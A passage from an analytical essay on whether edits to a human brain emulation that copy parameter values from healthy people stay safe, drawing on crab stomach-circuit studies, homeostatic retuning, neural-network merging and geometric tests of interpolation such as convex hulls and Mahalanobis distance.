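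Copying only from exceptional thinkers who stayed well would not remove a risk like this. Suppose a rare value sharpens people's thinking but also makes 300 out of every 1,000 people who have it psychotic. The other 700 stay healthy, and some of them are brilliant. Laboratories base reference intervals on people who are free of disease, and a record of healthy thinkers would likewise include the 700 and leave out the 300. The value would then seem safe because healthy people have lived with it. But something else in their brains may have protected the 700, and the emulation may lack it. To judge the risk, an engineer needs to know what share of people with the value fell ill, which a list of healthy values doesn't include.

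## Whether a value that works in one brain works in another

An engineer can safely copy a healthy value into an emulation only if the value has much the same effect whatever the rest of the brain is like. Even common, harmless values can fail this condition, as a hypothetical circuit shows.

Suppose a circuit has two parameters and works only if their product is between 0.9 and 1.1. The parameters are 0.5 and 2 in one healthy person and 2 and 0.5 in another, so both products are 1 and both circuits work. If an engineer sets each parameter to the midpoint, 1.25, the product is about 1.56 and the circuit fails, even though 1.25 is well within the healthy range for each parameter.

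Copying a single value is worse. If the engineer raises the first person's first parameter from 0.5 to the second person's 2 and leaves the other at 2, the product rises from 1 to 4, even though both values come from healthy people. Only about 12 per cent of the settings with both parameters between 0.5 and 2 give a working circuit.

She could have raised the first parameter safely by lowering the second in proportion. The circuit would then have passed through (1, 1) on its way to (2, 0.5) and worked throughout. But she couldn't have learned this from separate lists of healthy values for the two parameters.

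Averaging fails here because the circuit depends on the product of its parameters. If it needed their sum to stay near 2.5, the midpoint would work, but copying the single value would still fail because the sum would be 4. So even if averages of healthy brains turned out to work well, copying one value at a time might not be safe.

Yudkowsky points out that evolution tested the parts of a brain only together, which suggests that real brains have many such conditions. The best evidence on this comes from the neurons that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters.

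### The crab stomach circuit

Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University has spent decades studying the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of fewer than 30 neurons that controls the stomach of a crab or lobster. Part of it, the pyloric circuit, produces a rhythm in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts of electrical spikes in a fixed order about once a second. Researchers can find the same neuron in every animal, which they cannot do in human cortex, and they can easily see whether the rhythm is normal.

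Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, measured three potassium currents in the same stomach neuron in each of 22 crabs. The peak conductance of each current varied about three- to fourfold between animals. Peak conductance is how easily the current flows when the channels are open, so it roughly reflects how many channels the cell has. Modellers usually average such measurements, and the team wanted to know whether that works.

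The team built 2,000 model neurons with random amounts of five kinds of ion channel. Of these, 164 fired one spike per burst, and the team treated them as if they were recordings of one type of neuron from different animals. A neuron built from the average of their conductances fired three spikes per burst. The team then drew another 500 neurons from the region within about 1 SD of the average, where a modeller would normally look, and only 28 per cent fired one spike per burst.

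To fire a second spike, a neuron needs many sodium channels to start the spike and many potassium channels of one kind to reset the cell after the first. A neuron short of either fires only once. On a graph of sodium conductance against potassium conductance, the single-spike neurons therefore form an L along the two axes, and their average lies outside the L. Measurements of either conductance alone can't reveal this, because they show only that low values are common.

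The team's examples also show the effect of copying one value from one neuron to another. Three of the single-spike neurons, here called A, B and C, differ only in these two conductances. A has 400 units of sodium conductance and 20 of potassium, B has 50 and 20, and C has 50 and 100. If an engineer copies C's sodium value into A, the result is B, which is also a single-spike neuron. If she copies C's potassium value into A instead, the result has 400 and 100, both high, and should produce several spikes per burst.

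Firing three spikes isn't an illness, and the modellers chose the range of each conductance themselves. Averaging worked for the other groups, and the average of the two-spike neurons, for example, fired two spikes. Golowasch and colleagues say they don't know how often averaging fails in complex systems.

### Twenty million circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) moved from single neurons to a model of the whole pyloric circuit, with three neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of two of the neurons and six versions of the third, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from absent to overwhelming. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. To decide which circuits were normal, they measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts. A model circuit passed if each feature was within 2 SD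 of the lobsters' average. Of the simulated circuits, 452,516 passed, or 2.2 per cent.

The circuits that passed had little in common. They included all 150 possible combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested. The seventh had to be weak, and never appeared at its greatest strength in a circuit that passed. In one pair of circuits with almost identical rhythms, every conductance shown in the paper differed at least threefold.

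This result supports the proposal in one respect: a healthy circuit doesn't need one exact value of each parameter, so an engineer has room to make changes. But if she discards the one synapse strength that never appeared in a passing circuit and combines the remaining values at random, about 97 per cent of her circuits still fail, even though every value she uses comes from some circuit that works.

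That figure exaggerates the danger, because she would start from a working brain and change some of its values, whereas Prinz and colleagues chose every value from scratch. Their test was also strict. If the 15 features were independent, about half of healthy lobsters would fall outside the 2 SD limits on at least one. When the researchers required only that the neurons burst in the right order, 20 per cent of the model circuits passed. The outcome also depends on which parameters she changes. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025), another modelling study of this circuit, the rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own channels.

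### Values that vary together

If healthy circuits depend on combinations of values, those values should vary together across real animals. Goaillard and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, looked for this in the crab's LP neuron, which receives inhibition through fast and slow synapses. In 22 crabs, the strength of the fast input had a standard deviation (SD) of 32 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), and the slow input had an SD of 23. If the two varied independently, their total would have an SD of about 39. The measured SD of the total was 29, because crabs with a stronger slow input tended to have a weaker fast one (correlation −0.46).

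Part of this correlation may be an artefact. The team measured the total and calculated how much came from each type of synapse, so any error that raised one share lowered the other. But the slow input also tended to be stronger in crabs whose LP neuron had more of a certain excitatory current, which the team measured separately (correlation 0.56, 15 crabs).

Ion channels follow similar patterns. A cell builds its channels from RNA copies of the relevant genes, and researchers can count the copies in a single large neuron. Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009), in *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, counted the copies of eight channel genes in neurons that drive the crab's heart. The counts varied three- to ninefold between cells, but for 15 of the 28 possible pairs of genes, the two counts rose and fell together. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2007), in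 *Quantitative expression profiling of identified neurons reveals cell-specific constraints*, had found correlated genes in the stomach neurons too, but each type of neuron had a different set of correlated pairs, so an engineer could not apply one rule about sodium and potassium channels to a whole brain.

Genes could vary together only because the cell switches them on together, even if other combinations would work just as well. *Ionic current correlations underlie the global tuning* (Zhao and Golowasch, 2012) tested this by changing the conductances of living crab neurons with a dynamic clamp, which injects the current that extra channels would have carried or cancels the current of existing ones. Some pairs and triplets of conductances could change a great deal without altering a given feature of the neuron's activity, such as the timing of its bursts, provided they changed in the right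 proportions, with some rising together and others moving in opposite directions.

*Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* notes that in models of single neurons the working settings form a connected region, so an engineer could move between very different healthy settings without ever breaking the cell. She would need to change the parameters in the right proportions, though, and nobody knows those proportions for human neurons. Surgeons can provide too few cells to work them out for every cell type.

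### Circuits that fail differently under stress

Circuits that look equally healthy can also differ in how much disturbance they tolerate. In *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (2023), Marder reviews more than 15 years of experiments that heated the crab's stomach circuit. As the temperature rises from 7 to 23 °C, the rhythm speeds up, but in virtually every crab the neurons keep firing in the right order and proportions. With further heating, the rhythm becomes irregular and then stops. It breaks down differently in each animal, as one would expect if each had reached the same rhythm with different parameters.

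In recordings made at 11 °C, the laboratory's usual temperature, all the crabs look normal, but they respond differently to heat. Crabs caught in 2006 and 2016 had lost the rhythm completely by 31 °C, while crabs caught in 2012 and 2021, when the sea had been warmer, still produced it robustly at that temperature. Marder calls such differences "cryptic". Her group also found that a dose of potassium can alter a circuit for hours, though the change doesn't show until some further stress.

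Heat is a demanding test for a neuron because it speeds up some ion channels more than others, which upsets the timing between them. In models, a neuron whose channels are given random temperature responses usually fails when it warms up.

An engineer could hold an emulation's temperature constant, but the emulated person will still have sleepless nights, grief, arguments and perhaps drugs. An edit could make her less able to cope with them, even if she seems normal when she isn't under stress. Marder speculates that people with epilepsy, multiple sclerosis or post-traumatic stress may be closer to such a breakdown than others, and show it only under stress. The evidence from crabs doesn't establish this for people, but it is a reason to test an edited emulation under stress and compare it with an unedited copy under the same stress.

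### Values a brain grew up with

A healthy person with an unusual value has typically had it for years, and the rest of her brain developed around it. An edit imposes the value on a brain that developed around a different one. Researchers can't compare these cases directly in people, but they can compare an animal's sudden loss of a brain area with a loss it has had time to adjust to.

Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced the motor cortex in rats that had learned a precise lever-pressing skill, which severely disrupted the skill. Yet rats can still perform such a skill after they recover from permanent damage to the same area. The team found a similar contrast in zebra finches with NIf, an area that sends signals to the main song area, HVC. Suddenly silencing NIf disturbed activity in HVC and degraded the song, but after permanent damage to NIf, both recovered within days.

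Other studies agree about the birds. *Singing activity-driven Arc expression associated with vocal acoustic plasticity in juvenile songbird* reviews experiments in which damaging or silencing NIf in adults disrupted the order of the song for hours to days. But *An avian cortical circuit for chunking tutor song syllables* reports that in young birds still learning, silencing NIf removes the structure the song has begun to acquire. Monkeys are similar to the rats. According to *Methods matter*, either of two areas can start a rapid eye movement, and a monkey that permanently loses one has only temporary trouble.

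A finch that lost the brain region NIf a month ago can sing properly, but one whose NIf went silent a minute ago cannot, because the rest of its brain has not had time to adjust. Recordings of only the recovered birds would show that a finch can do without NIf, but they would be a poor guide to what happens in the first hour after NIf stops working. Records of healthy people have the same limitation, because those people have had decades to adjust to their own values.

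The finding also suggests that the early harm from an edit may pass, so an engineer who tested an emulation only in the first hour might reject an edit that would have turned out well.

Recovery can take much longer than a few days, though, and may be incomplete. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted a large share of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult songbirds. The song was badly degraded for 30 to 90 days and then became highly similar to the original. But single neurons still fired less than normal while the lights were off, and one kind of slow electrical wave remained unusually strong. After a similar edit, a person's brain might also work differently from before, even if their conversation returned to normal.

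### Mixing trained neural networks

Artificial neural networks make it much easier to study mixtures of working systems, because researchers can train as many as they like and set every parameter exactly. These networks consist of simple units joined by adjustable weights. For example, a tiny network can compute *x* − *y* with two internal units. In one trained version, the first unit receives *x* and adds it to the output, and the second receives *y* and subtracts it. In another version, the two units' roles are swapped, and the result is still correct. Averaging the two versions' weights makes each unit receive half of *x* plus half of *y*, but its output weight becomes the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

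Large networks have the same problem, since nothing in training determines which unit will do which job. The straight line between the weights of two separately trained networks usually passes through networks that perform badly. The rise in error along the line is called the error barrier.

Reordering the units can remove much of the barrier. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units of one network to match those of the other as closely as possible. Reordering doesn't change what a network computes, provided each unit keeps its connections. They could then mix two independently trained image-recognition networks without any error barrier. They also give a counterexample, so matching does not always work.

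Shared early training can help too. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and colleagues (2019) made two copies of a network at various points in training, trained them on the same data in different random orders, and measured the barrier between the finished copies. According to *Model Merging* (2026), standard image networks become stable early in training. Copies that separate after that point end up in the same region, with almost no barrier along the straight line between them.

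Mixing more than two networks is harder. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) criticises a method that matches each network to the average of all the others, because that average may be a bad network. It proposes matching and merging networks in pairs instead, so that eight become four, then two, then one.

Human brains share something like early training, since genes and normal development give everyone the same main regions and many of the same pathways. But within a region, nobody can say which neuron in one person corresponds to a given neuron in another, so copying the strength of one synapse from a brilliant physicist makes no more sense than copying one weight between unmatched neural networks. Copying an overall quantity, such as the average density of an ion channel in a region, avoids this problem.

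Matching the components of different brains doesn't avoid the problem of interactions. Golowasch's model neurons were already matched, because a sodium conductance in one corresponds to a sodium conductance in another, but a neuron built from their average conductances still fired the wrong number of spikes. One difference from artificial networks does favour the proposal. A living brain keeps adjusting itself, while a mixed network changes only if someone trains it further.

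### Whether the brain would retune itself

Supporters of the proposal can reply that an edit need not be perfect, because neurons would compensate for it through homeostatic plasticity. When a neuron is too active or too quiet for a long time, it changes its channels and synapses to bring its activity back towards a target.

*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (Stolting and Beer, 2026) reviews the evidence that neurons compensate for changes in their activity. When researchers isolate pyloric neurons from their circuit, the neurons at first fall silent and respond to stimulation with single spikes rather than bursts. After three days in a dish, they respond with normal-looking bursts. If researchers cut the circuit's input from the rest of the nervous system, its rhythm stops and then returns over several days, sometimes coming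 and going before it settles. Rat neurons and human neurons grown from stem cells also compensate for too much or too little activity. When living animals lose sight in one eye, activity in the affected visual cortex falls and then recovers over several days.

Neurons may return to normal activity without returning to normal function. Stolting and Beer point out that it is unclear whether the visual cortex still processes images as it did before. Even in the stomach circuit, it is puzzling that the neurons recover the right order, since each seems to detect only its own activity.

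In one study, researchers used 100 model circuits that produced a pyloric-like rhythm. They disturbed the excitability of two neurons in each circuit and let each neuron adjust its own excitability to bring its average activity back to a target. For every circuit, they searched for targets and other settings that would restore the rhythm. In 71 circuits, they found settings that restored it after every disturbance they tried. In 26, they found settings that worked after only some disturbances, and in 3 they found none that worked.

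Retuning succeeded when, among all the circuits that the adjustments could reach, only those with the right rhythm had the target levels of activity. If a faulty circuit had the same average activity, retuning could produce that circuit instead. In one circuit, making a neuron more excitable lowered its average activity, so the neuron's adjustments moved its activity further from the target. Retuning could also push a working circuit out of its rhythm.

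These are simple models with two adjustable parameters, so the 71 per cent figure can't be used to estimate how often a human brain would recover from an edit. They do show that retuning helps after some changes and does harm after others. Retuning can also undo an enhancement. If an engineer adds sodium channels to make neurons fire more readily and the neurons compensate fully, they return to their old level of activity, and any benefit that depended on the higher level disappears. To keep the benefit, the engineer would also have to change the neurons' target, and nobody has measured the healthy human range of those targets.

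Retuning also changes parameters that the engineer never edited. Stolting and Beer note that real circuits often recover with different conductances than before. An emulation whose values were all within the healthy range on the day of the edit might therefore have some outside it a month later.

The reply applies only to an emulation that includes the machinery for retuning. A pyloric neuron appears to track its activity through the calcium that enters when it fires. The emulation needs that signal or an equivalent, the right target for each type of cell, and the rules by which cells add or remove channels and strengthen or weaken synapses. A single rule may not be enough. *Distinct Strategies Regulate Correlated Ion Channel mRNAs and Ionic Currents* (Viteri, Temporal and Schulz, 2024) found signs that neurons that are always active balance their currents differently from those that are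 active only now and then. The chemical surroundings also matter, since *Neuromodulators, not activity, control coordinated expression of ionic currents* (Khorkova and Golowasch, 2007) attributes some of the coordination between currents to chemicals that reach the neuron from elsewhere.

Eon's fly model lacks most of this machinery, so it could not retune itself. An emulation that had the machinery would also have to run for long enough to finish retuning. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, 1/120th of real time, the three days that isolated crab neurons need to recover would take almost a year, and the 90 days that some of the songbirds needed would take about 30 years.

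## Whether trait combinations never seen together count as extrapolation

Suppose an engineer edits six parameters of an emulation and copies each new value from a different healthy person. Each value has a record of health, but the set of six may have none, because perhaps nobody has ever had all six at once. Whether the edited emulation is still inside human variation depends on what "inside" means, and there are at least four reasonable definitions:

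- *Range test:* every parameter lies within its own healthy range, whatever the values of the others.
- *Hull test:* the combination lies in the convex hull of the people on record, the smallest region that contains all of them and every straight line between them.
- *Rarity test:* the combination is not too rare in the joint distribution, which describes how often each combination of values occurs in healthy people.
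- *Mechanism test:* the combination keeps the brain within the conditions under which its known mechanisms work.

The hull test is the usual mathematical definition of interpolation. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, explains that a point lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the observed points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the record contains only two people, the hull is the line segment between them. Going further along the same line is extrapolation, and Ord coins "hyperpolation" for leaving the line.

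Four made-up cases show how much the choice of test matters. In the first two, the emulation has a pair of cortical regions whose sizes correlate at 0.8 across healthy people. Either both regions are 2 SD larger than average, or one is 2 SD larger and the other 2 SD smaller. The third case is an emulation in the top 1 per cent on six unrelated traits. The fourth is a healthy newborn on whom the engineer has 100 unrelated measurements. The table compares each case with everyone ever born, assuming all the quantities follow bell curves. The rarity test uses an arbitrary cut-off of one in a million.

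| Case | Range test | Hull test | Rarity test | Mechanism test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions large | Inside | Inside | Inside (1 in 9) | Inside, if the regions only need to match |
| One large, one small | Inside | Inside | Outside (1 in 485 million) | Outside, if the regions need to match |
| Top 1 per cent on six unrelated traits | Inside | Inside | Inside (1 in 75,000) | Unknown |
| Healthy newborn, 100 measurements | Inside | Outside | Inside (typical) | Inside, though only her health shows it |

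The hull test gives the oddest results here, because the mismatched regions pass it and the healthy newborn fails.

### Separate ranges miss mismatches

The range test cannot distinguish the matched regions from the mismatched ones, since all four sizes are 2 SD from average. A measure that can is the squared Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis. If *x* and *y* are the two sizes, in SDs from their averages, and *ρ* is the correlation between them, then

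*D*² = (*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *ρ*²).

For unrelated regions, *ρ* is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary squared distance, *x*² + *y*², which is 8 for both pairs. With a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or about 4.4, for the matched pair and (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or 40, for the mismatched pair.

The reason is clearer from the sum and difference of the two sizes. People whose regions are both large or both small are common, so the sum varies a lot, with an SD of about 1.9. The matched pair's sum of 4 is only 2.1 SD from average. But regions that correlate this strongly rarely differ much in size, so the difference has an SD of only 0.63. The mismatched pair's difference of 4 is 6.3 SD from average. Squaring 2.1 and 6.3 gives the two distances.

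For two bell-shaped quantities, the share of people at least as unusual as a given combination is *e* to the power −*D*²/2. About one person in 9 is at least as unusual as the matched pair. For the mismatched pair, the share is about one in 485 million, or about 16 people alive today.

The range test is too permissive, because a single region 6.3 SD from its average would fail it while an equally unusual mismatch between regions passes. Mismatches can do damage. Deacon attributes Williams syndrome to this kind of disproportion between regions, and most of the model crab circuits that combined individually acceptable values at random didn't work.

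### Counting the combinations nobody has had

A combination of trait values can be new even if no two of them conflict. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If five traits are unrelated, one person in ten billion is in the top 1 per cent on all of them, or about 12 people in history. For six unrelated traits the expected number is about 0.1, so there is nearly a 90 per cent chance that no such person has ever been born.

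The figure of 117 billion is rough. The bureau describes the calculation as part science and part art, because there are no demographic data for more than 99 per cent of human existence. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method, and notes that estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC range from 1 million to 20 million. Even if the true total were twice as large, the expected number of people with all six traits would only rise to about 0.2.

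A combination can also be new when each value is ordinary. Half of all people are above average on any one bell-shaped trait, so one in 137 billion is above average on all of 37 unrelated traits, and the expected number of such people in history is slightly less than one. With 50 such traits, a newborn has about one chance in 9,600 of sharing her pattern of above- and below-average traits with anyone born before her.

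Correlations between traits change these counts, especially at the extremes. In *The number of exceptional people*, Gignac simulated how many people combine high intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. According to a forum summary of the paper, he used correlations of −0.03 between intelligence and conscientiousness, 0.07 between intelligence and emotional stability, and 0.42 between conscientiousness and emotional stability. About 16 per cent of people are above average on all three, compared with 12.5 per cent if the traits were unrelated. Just under 85 people per million are at least 2 SD above average on all three, compared with 12 per million if the traits were unrelated. At 3 SD, the figure is one person in 20 million, according to ZME Science, compared with about one in 400 million if the traits were unrelated.

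Mental abilities correlate positively, so people who are exceptional in several of them are less rare than the first calculation suggests. If every pair of the six traits correlated at 0.3, about 170,000 people in history would have been in the top 1 per cent on all six, rather than probably none. An engineer who raises several related abilities together may therefore have many precedents. But the same correlations make it rarer for someone to be high on one ability and low on another, so there may be fewer precedents than she expects if she raises only one.

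These counts concern traits, and she has no such correlations for the biophysical parameters of human neurons.

A combination of traits that nobody has ever had can still lie in the hull. If the six traits are unrelated, probably nobody has been in the top 1 per cent on all of them, but about 700 people will have had a higher total across the six than the emulation. Each of them scored higher than the emulation on some traits and lower on others, and a weighted average of people like them gives the emulation's combination. The hull test therefore classes the combination as interpolation.

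### The convex hull excludes nearly every newborn

The hull test becomes far too strict as the number of parameters grows. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) measured how often a new image lies in the hull of the images on which a neural network trained. One of their networks describes each image with 512 numbers. When they used ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90 per cent of new photographs lay within the hull of about a million others. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and to 1 per cent with 30.

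The problem arises with even fewer features when each is yes-or-no. Balestriero and colleagues point out that no corner of a cube lies in the hull of the other corners, however many dimensions the cube has. If three harmless features can each be present or absent, and researchers have seen seven of the eight combinations in healthy people, the eighth is still outside the hull.

Balestriero and colleagues also quote a theorem that they credit to Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi (1988). In their version, if *N* random points fill a ball in *d* dimensions, the next point almost certainly lies outside their hull when *N* is less than 2^(*d*/2)/*d* and inside it when *N* is greater. By that formula, the 117 billion people ever born would not enclose the next person from about 86 unrelated dimensions upward.

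But the formula doesn't match Bárány and Füredi's result, which concerns when every one of the *N* points is a corner of the hull, so that none lies inside the hull of the others. For 117 billion people, this happens at roughly 65 to 75 dimensions. It takes fewer dimensions for just the next person to fall outside the hull of everyone before them.

The number of random points needed to enclose the next one depends on how the points are distributed. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) reports that points spread evenly through a ball enclose most of it only if there are about *d*^(*d*/2) of them, and that points spread evenly through a cube need about 2.14^*d*. *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis, 2022) gives about *e*^(*d*/2) for bell-shaped quantities. Everyone ever born would therefore fail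 to enclose the next person at about 18 dimensions for the ball, 34 for the cube and 51 for bell-shaped quantities. The correct theorems make the hull test even stricter than the figure of 86 suggests.

The result for bell curves arises because many small departures from average add up. With 51 unrelated parameters, a typical person is about 7.1 SD from the average person (the square root of 51). Suppose we score everyone by how far they depart from average in the same direction as this person, with the same blend of highs and lows, so that this person scores 7.1 SD. A randomly chosen person has about one chance in 2 trillion of scoring as high, so there is only about a 5 per cent chance that anyone else ever has. Almost everyone therefore has the highest score ever for their own blend of traits, and lies outside the hull because no weighted average of other people can reach that score.

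All these theorems assume that the points are independent draws from a single known distribution, and they are exact only in the limit as the number of dimensions grows. Real people are related to one another, and their parameters don't follow perfect bell curves, so the difference between 40 dimensions and 51 deserves little weight. Uncertainty about how many people have lived matters less, since doubling the number adds only about 1.4 dimensions to the bell-curve figure.

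Correlation between parameters had a large effect on the count of exceptional people, but it doesn't affect the bell-curve threshold. Brazitikos and colleagues note that stretching or tilting the whole cloud of points doesn't change the share that the hull encloses. Two parameters with a correlation of 0.8 still count as two dimensions, and a parameter adds a dimension unless the others determine it exactly. The hull test therefore gives a direction in which people barely differ the same weight as one in which they differ greatly, so someone could fall outside the hull by less than the measurement error.

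The problem is worse for a whole emulation, which might have 86 trillion parameters, because the flat space through 117 billion points has fewer than 117 billion dimensions. If those parameters varied freely, a newborn would almost certainly be outside that space as well as the hull, which would make her a case of Ord's hyperpolation.

Under the hull test, almost every child would count as a dangerous extrapolation, yet most newborns are healthy. Failing the test therefore can't be a good reason to reject an edit.

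### Replies to the convex-hull result

Balestriero and colleagues similarly reject the hull as a guide to performance, because their networks perform well on images outside it. Earlier work had already observed that new cases usually fall outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the same definition and notes that in many dimensions most of a region's volume lies near its boundary. In a 50-dimensional ball, for example, 92 per cent of the volume is in the outermost 5 per cent of the radius.

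Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the mathematics but argues that Balestriero and colleagues measured the wrong space. He imagines two neurons that respond to position along a line, each most strongly at a different position. A position between two known positions is inside their hull. But on a plot of one neuron's activity against the other's, the same positions trace a curve, and every point between the known ones lies off the straight line joining them, and so outside their hull.

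The choice of description matters just as much for the made-up circuit that works only if its two parameters multiply to about 1. The hull of the two healthy people is the line between them. It contains the midpoint, which fails, but not the setting with both values at 1, which works. If an engineer records the logarithms of the parameters instead, that working setting becomes the midpoint.

Bonnasse-Gahot tested his argument on networks that recognise handwritten digits or small photographs. He took the activity of 128 artificial neurons in each network's last hidden layer and trained a second network to compress it into a few numbers and reconstruct it. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original accuracy. In that compressed description, nearly all new images lay inside the hull of the training images.

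With 16 numbers per image, about half of the new images were outside the hull, so he could compare the two groups. Whether an image was inside the hull did not reliably predict whether a network would classify it correctly. Its distance to the nearest training image was a better predictor. Networks were more likely to misclassify images that were inside the hull but far from any training image, and they usually classified images correctly if they were just outside the hull but close to a training image.

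Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They generated points that depend on a single hidden number but lie on a curve through many dimensions, and found that the sample needed to enclose a new point still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. They and Bonnasse-Gahot agree about that geometry but disagree about whether to measure along the curve. Bonnasse-Gahot's approach would be attractive for brains if anyone had a short description of human variation. He could check that eight numbers were enough by confirming that the network still worked. Nobody can do the same for a human brain, and eight numbers that preserved someone's test scores might leave out whatever keeps that person sane.

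The result about distance is more useful to the engineer, because she starts from a healthy brain. With 100 unrelated parameters, two random people are typically about 14 SD apart, while an emulation with three of those parameters changed by 1 SD each is only 1.7 SD from its original. This closeness to a brain known to work counts in favour of small edits, and neither the range test nor the hull test captures it. But it creates only a presumption, because the networks were small, the tasks were simple, and a short move in the wrong direction can change how a cell fires, as the crab neurons show.

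The arguments from successful networks and healthy newborns also have a gap. The new images came from the same collections as the training images, and newborns come from the same process that produced earlier generations. If 990 of the last 1,000 babies were healthy, about 990 of the next 1,000 will probably be healthy too, even though each is a new combination. Healthy newborns show that novelty alone is not dangerous, but they are poor evidence about combinations that an engineer chose, because an edited emulation doesn't come from that process.

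### Rarity depends on what the engineer counts

The rarity test accounts for this, since it measures how readily the ordinary human process would produce a given combination. It accepts most newborns and rejects the mismatched regions. Its weakness is that the result depends on choices the engineer has to make.

The result of the rarity test depends on which parameters the engineer counts. Taken alone, the mismatched pair has a squared distance of 40, and one person in 485 million is at least that unusual. If the engineer also includes 98 unrelated parameters with ordinary values, each adds about 1 to the squared distance. The total is then 138, and about one person in 140 is at least that unusual across all 100 parameters. With 998 unrelated parameters instead of 98, the figure is about one person in five. The mismatch is just as severe, but ordinary variation in the other parameters hides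 it, so an engineer could get almost any edit through the test by counting enough irrelevant parameters.

Conversely, a perfectly average brain has a squared distance of zero and so appears safest, even though almost certainly nobody has ever had one.

The engineer also has to choose a scale. Converting millimetres to inches doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, but taking logarithms does. Suppose a parameter has a median of 1, and each SD on the logarithmic scale doubles or halves it. A value of 8 is three doublings, or 3 SD, above the median, and about one person in 740 reaches it. If she instead treats the raw values as a bell curve, their mean is 1.27 and their SD is 1, so 8 is 6.7 SD above the mean and only about one person in history should have reached it. A value of one eighth is as rare as 8 on the logarithmic scale, but it looks ordinary on the raw scale because it is only 1.1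 SD below the mean.

Even after she has settled both questions, extreme rarity is hard to estimate. For the mismatched pair, the formula simplifies to 8/(1 − *ρ*). If a study of 100 people finds a correlation of 0.8, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.72 to 0.86. Across that range, the frequency of the mismatch falls from one person in 1.6 million to one in 2.6 trillion.

The engineer can avoid assuming bell curves by using half-space depth. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) defines the depth of a combination as the smallest share of the population on one side of a straight boundary drawn through it. A combination in the middle of the population has a depth near one half. If the population follows bell curves, the depth is about 1.8 per cent for the matched regions and one in 8 billion for the mismatched ones. But when she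 has many parameters and only a finite record, nearly every newborn falls outside the hull and has a depth of zero, because some boundary through the newborn's combination leaves everyone in the record on the other side.

The Mahalanobis distance also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 parameters, the engineer has to estimate 499,500 correlations. She also needs more people than parameters, because otherwise some blends of parameters won't vary in her sample, and the formula will involve dividing by zero. For 86 trillion parameters, she would need more than 700 times as many people as have ever been born. The rarity test is therefore only practical for small groups of parameters, and it doesn't provide a way to choose them.

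### What the mechanism test would need

The mechanism test is the most direct check of whether the edited brain will work. A pair of common values could fail it because they clash, and a value that no human has had could pass because nothing in the brain depends on the old limit. In the made-up circuit, an engineer who knows the rule for the product does not need records of healthy people.

She has a few rules of this kind for real brains. For instance, cortex with too little inhibition for its excitation is prone to seizures, so she would know to check inhibition after strengthening excitatory synapses. But an edit could follow every known rule and still break one that neuroscientists haven't found. Researchers don't fully understand even the crab's stomach circuit, and they know far less about what keeps a person's beliefs sane or motives stable.

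Records of healthy people also can't show the effects of conditions that never vary. Ord notes that if a variable was constant in all the data, many different rules for its effect will fit the data equally well. All healthy human brains run at nearly the same temperature, so no survey of them could show how their safe combinations of traits would change at another one. The records also don't cover types of ion channel that no human has. If the engineer changes the temperature or adds such a channel, she has to rely on knowledge of the mechanisms or on tests.

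Where she does know a mechanism, she can use it to repair the rarity test by working out which parameters to count together and on what scale. She should use logarithms for parameters that multiply, and she can ignore how often parameters occur together if they don't affect each other.

### Whether a new combination is an extrapolation

One answer is that it is, because nobody has tested it. Let *a* be 1 if someone has a certain rare value and 0 otherwise, and let *b* do the same for a rare value of another parameter. Suppose each value on its own raises a test score by 10 points. The total gain is then

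10*a* + 10*b* + *c*·*ab*,

where *c* is the interaction, meaning any extra effect of having both. If nobody has ever had both, *ab* is zero for every person on record. A *c* of zero, which gives a gain of 20 points, fits the data perfectly, and so does a *c* of −100, which gives a disastrous loss of 80. For six edits there are 57 possible interactions among two or more of them, and records of people who each had only one of the six values contain no information about any of the 57.

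This argument is logically sound, but it applies equally to a newborn's 50 traits, whose exact combination is also new. To treat the edit differently, the argument's supporters have to explain why large interactions between traits are more likely after an edit. Their reason is that a newborn's brain develops with its trait values, whereas an edited adult brain developed with different ones.

The opposite answer is that a new combination is harmless if effects are additive, meaning that each change has the same effect whatever the other values are. Then *c* is zero, and the engineer can add up what she knows about the separate values even though nobody has had them together. The best support for this answer is that every child carries a new combination of genes, and geneticists have evidence that many effects on traits are close to additive across a population.

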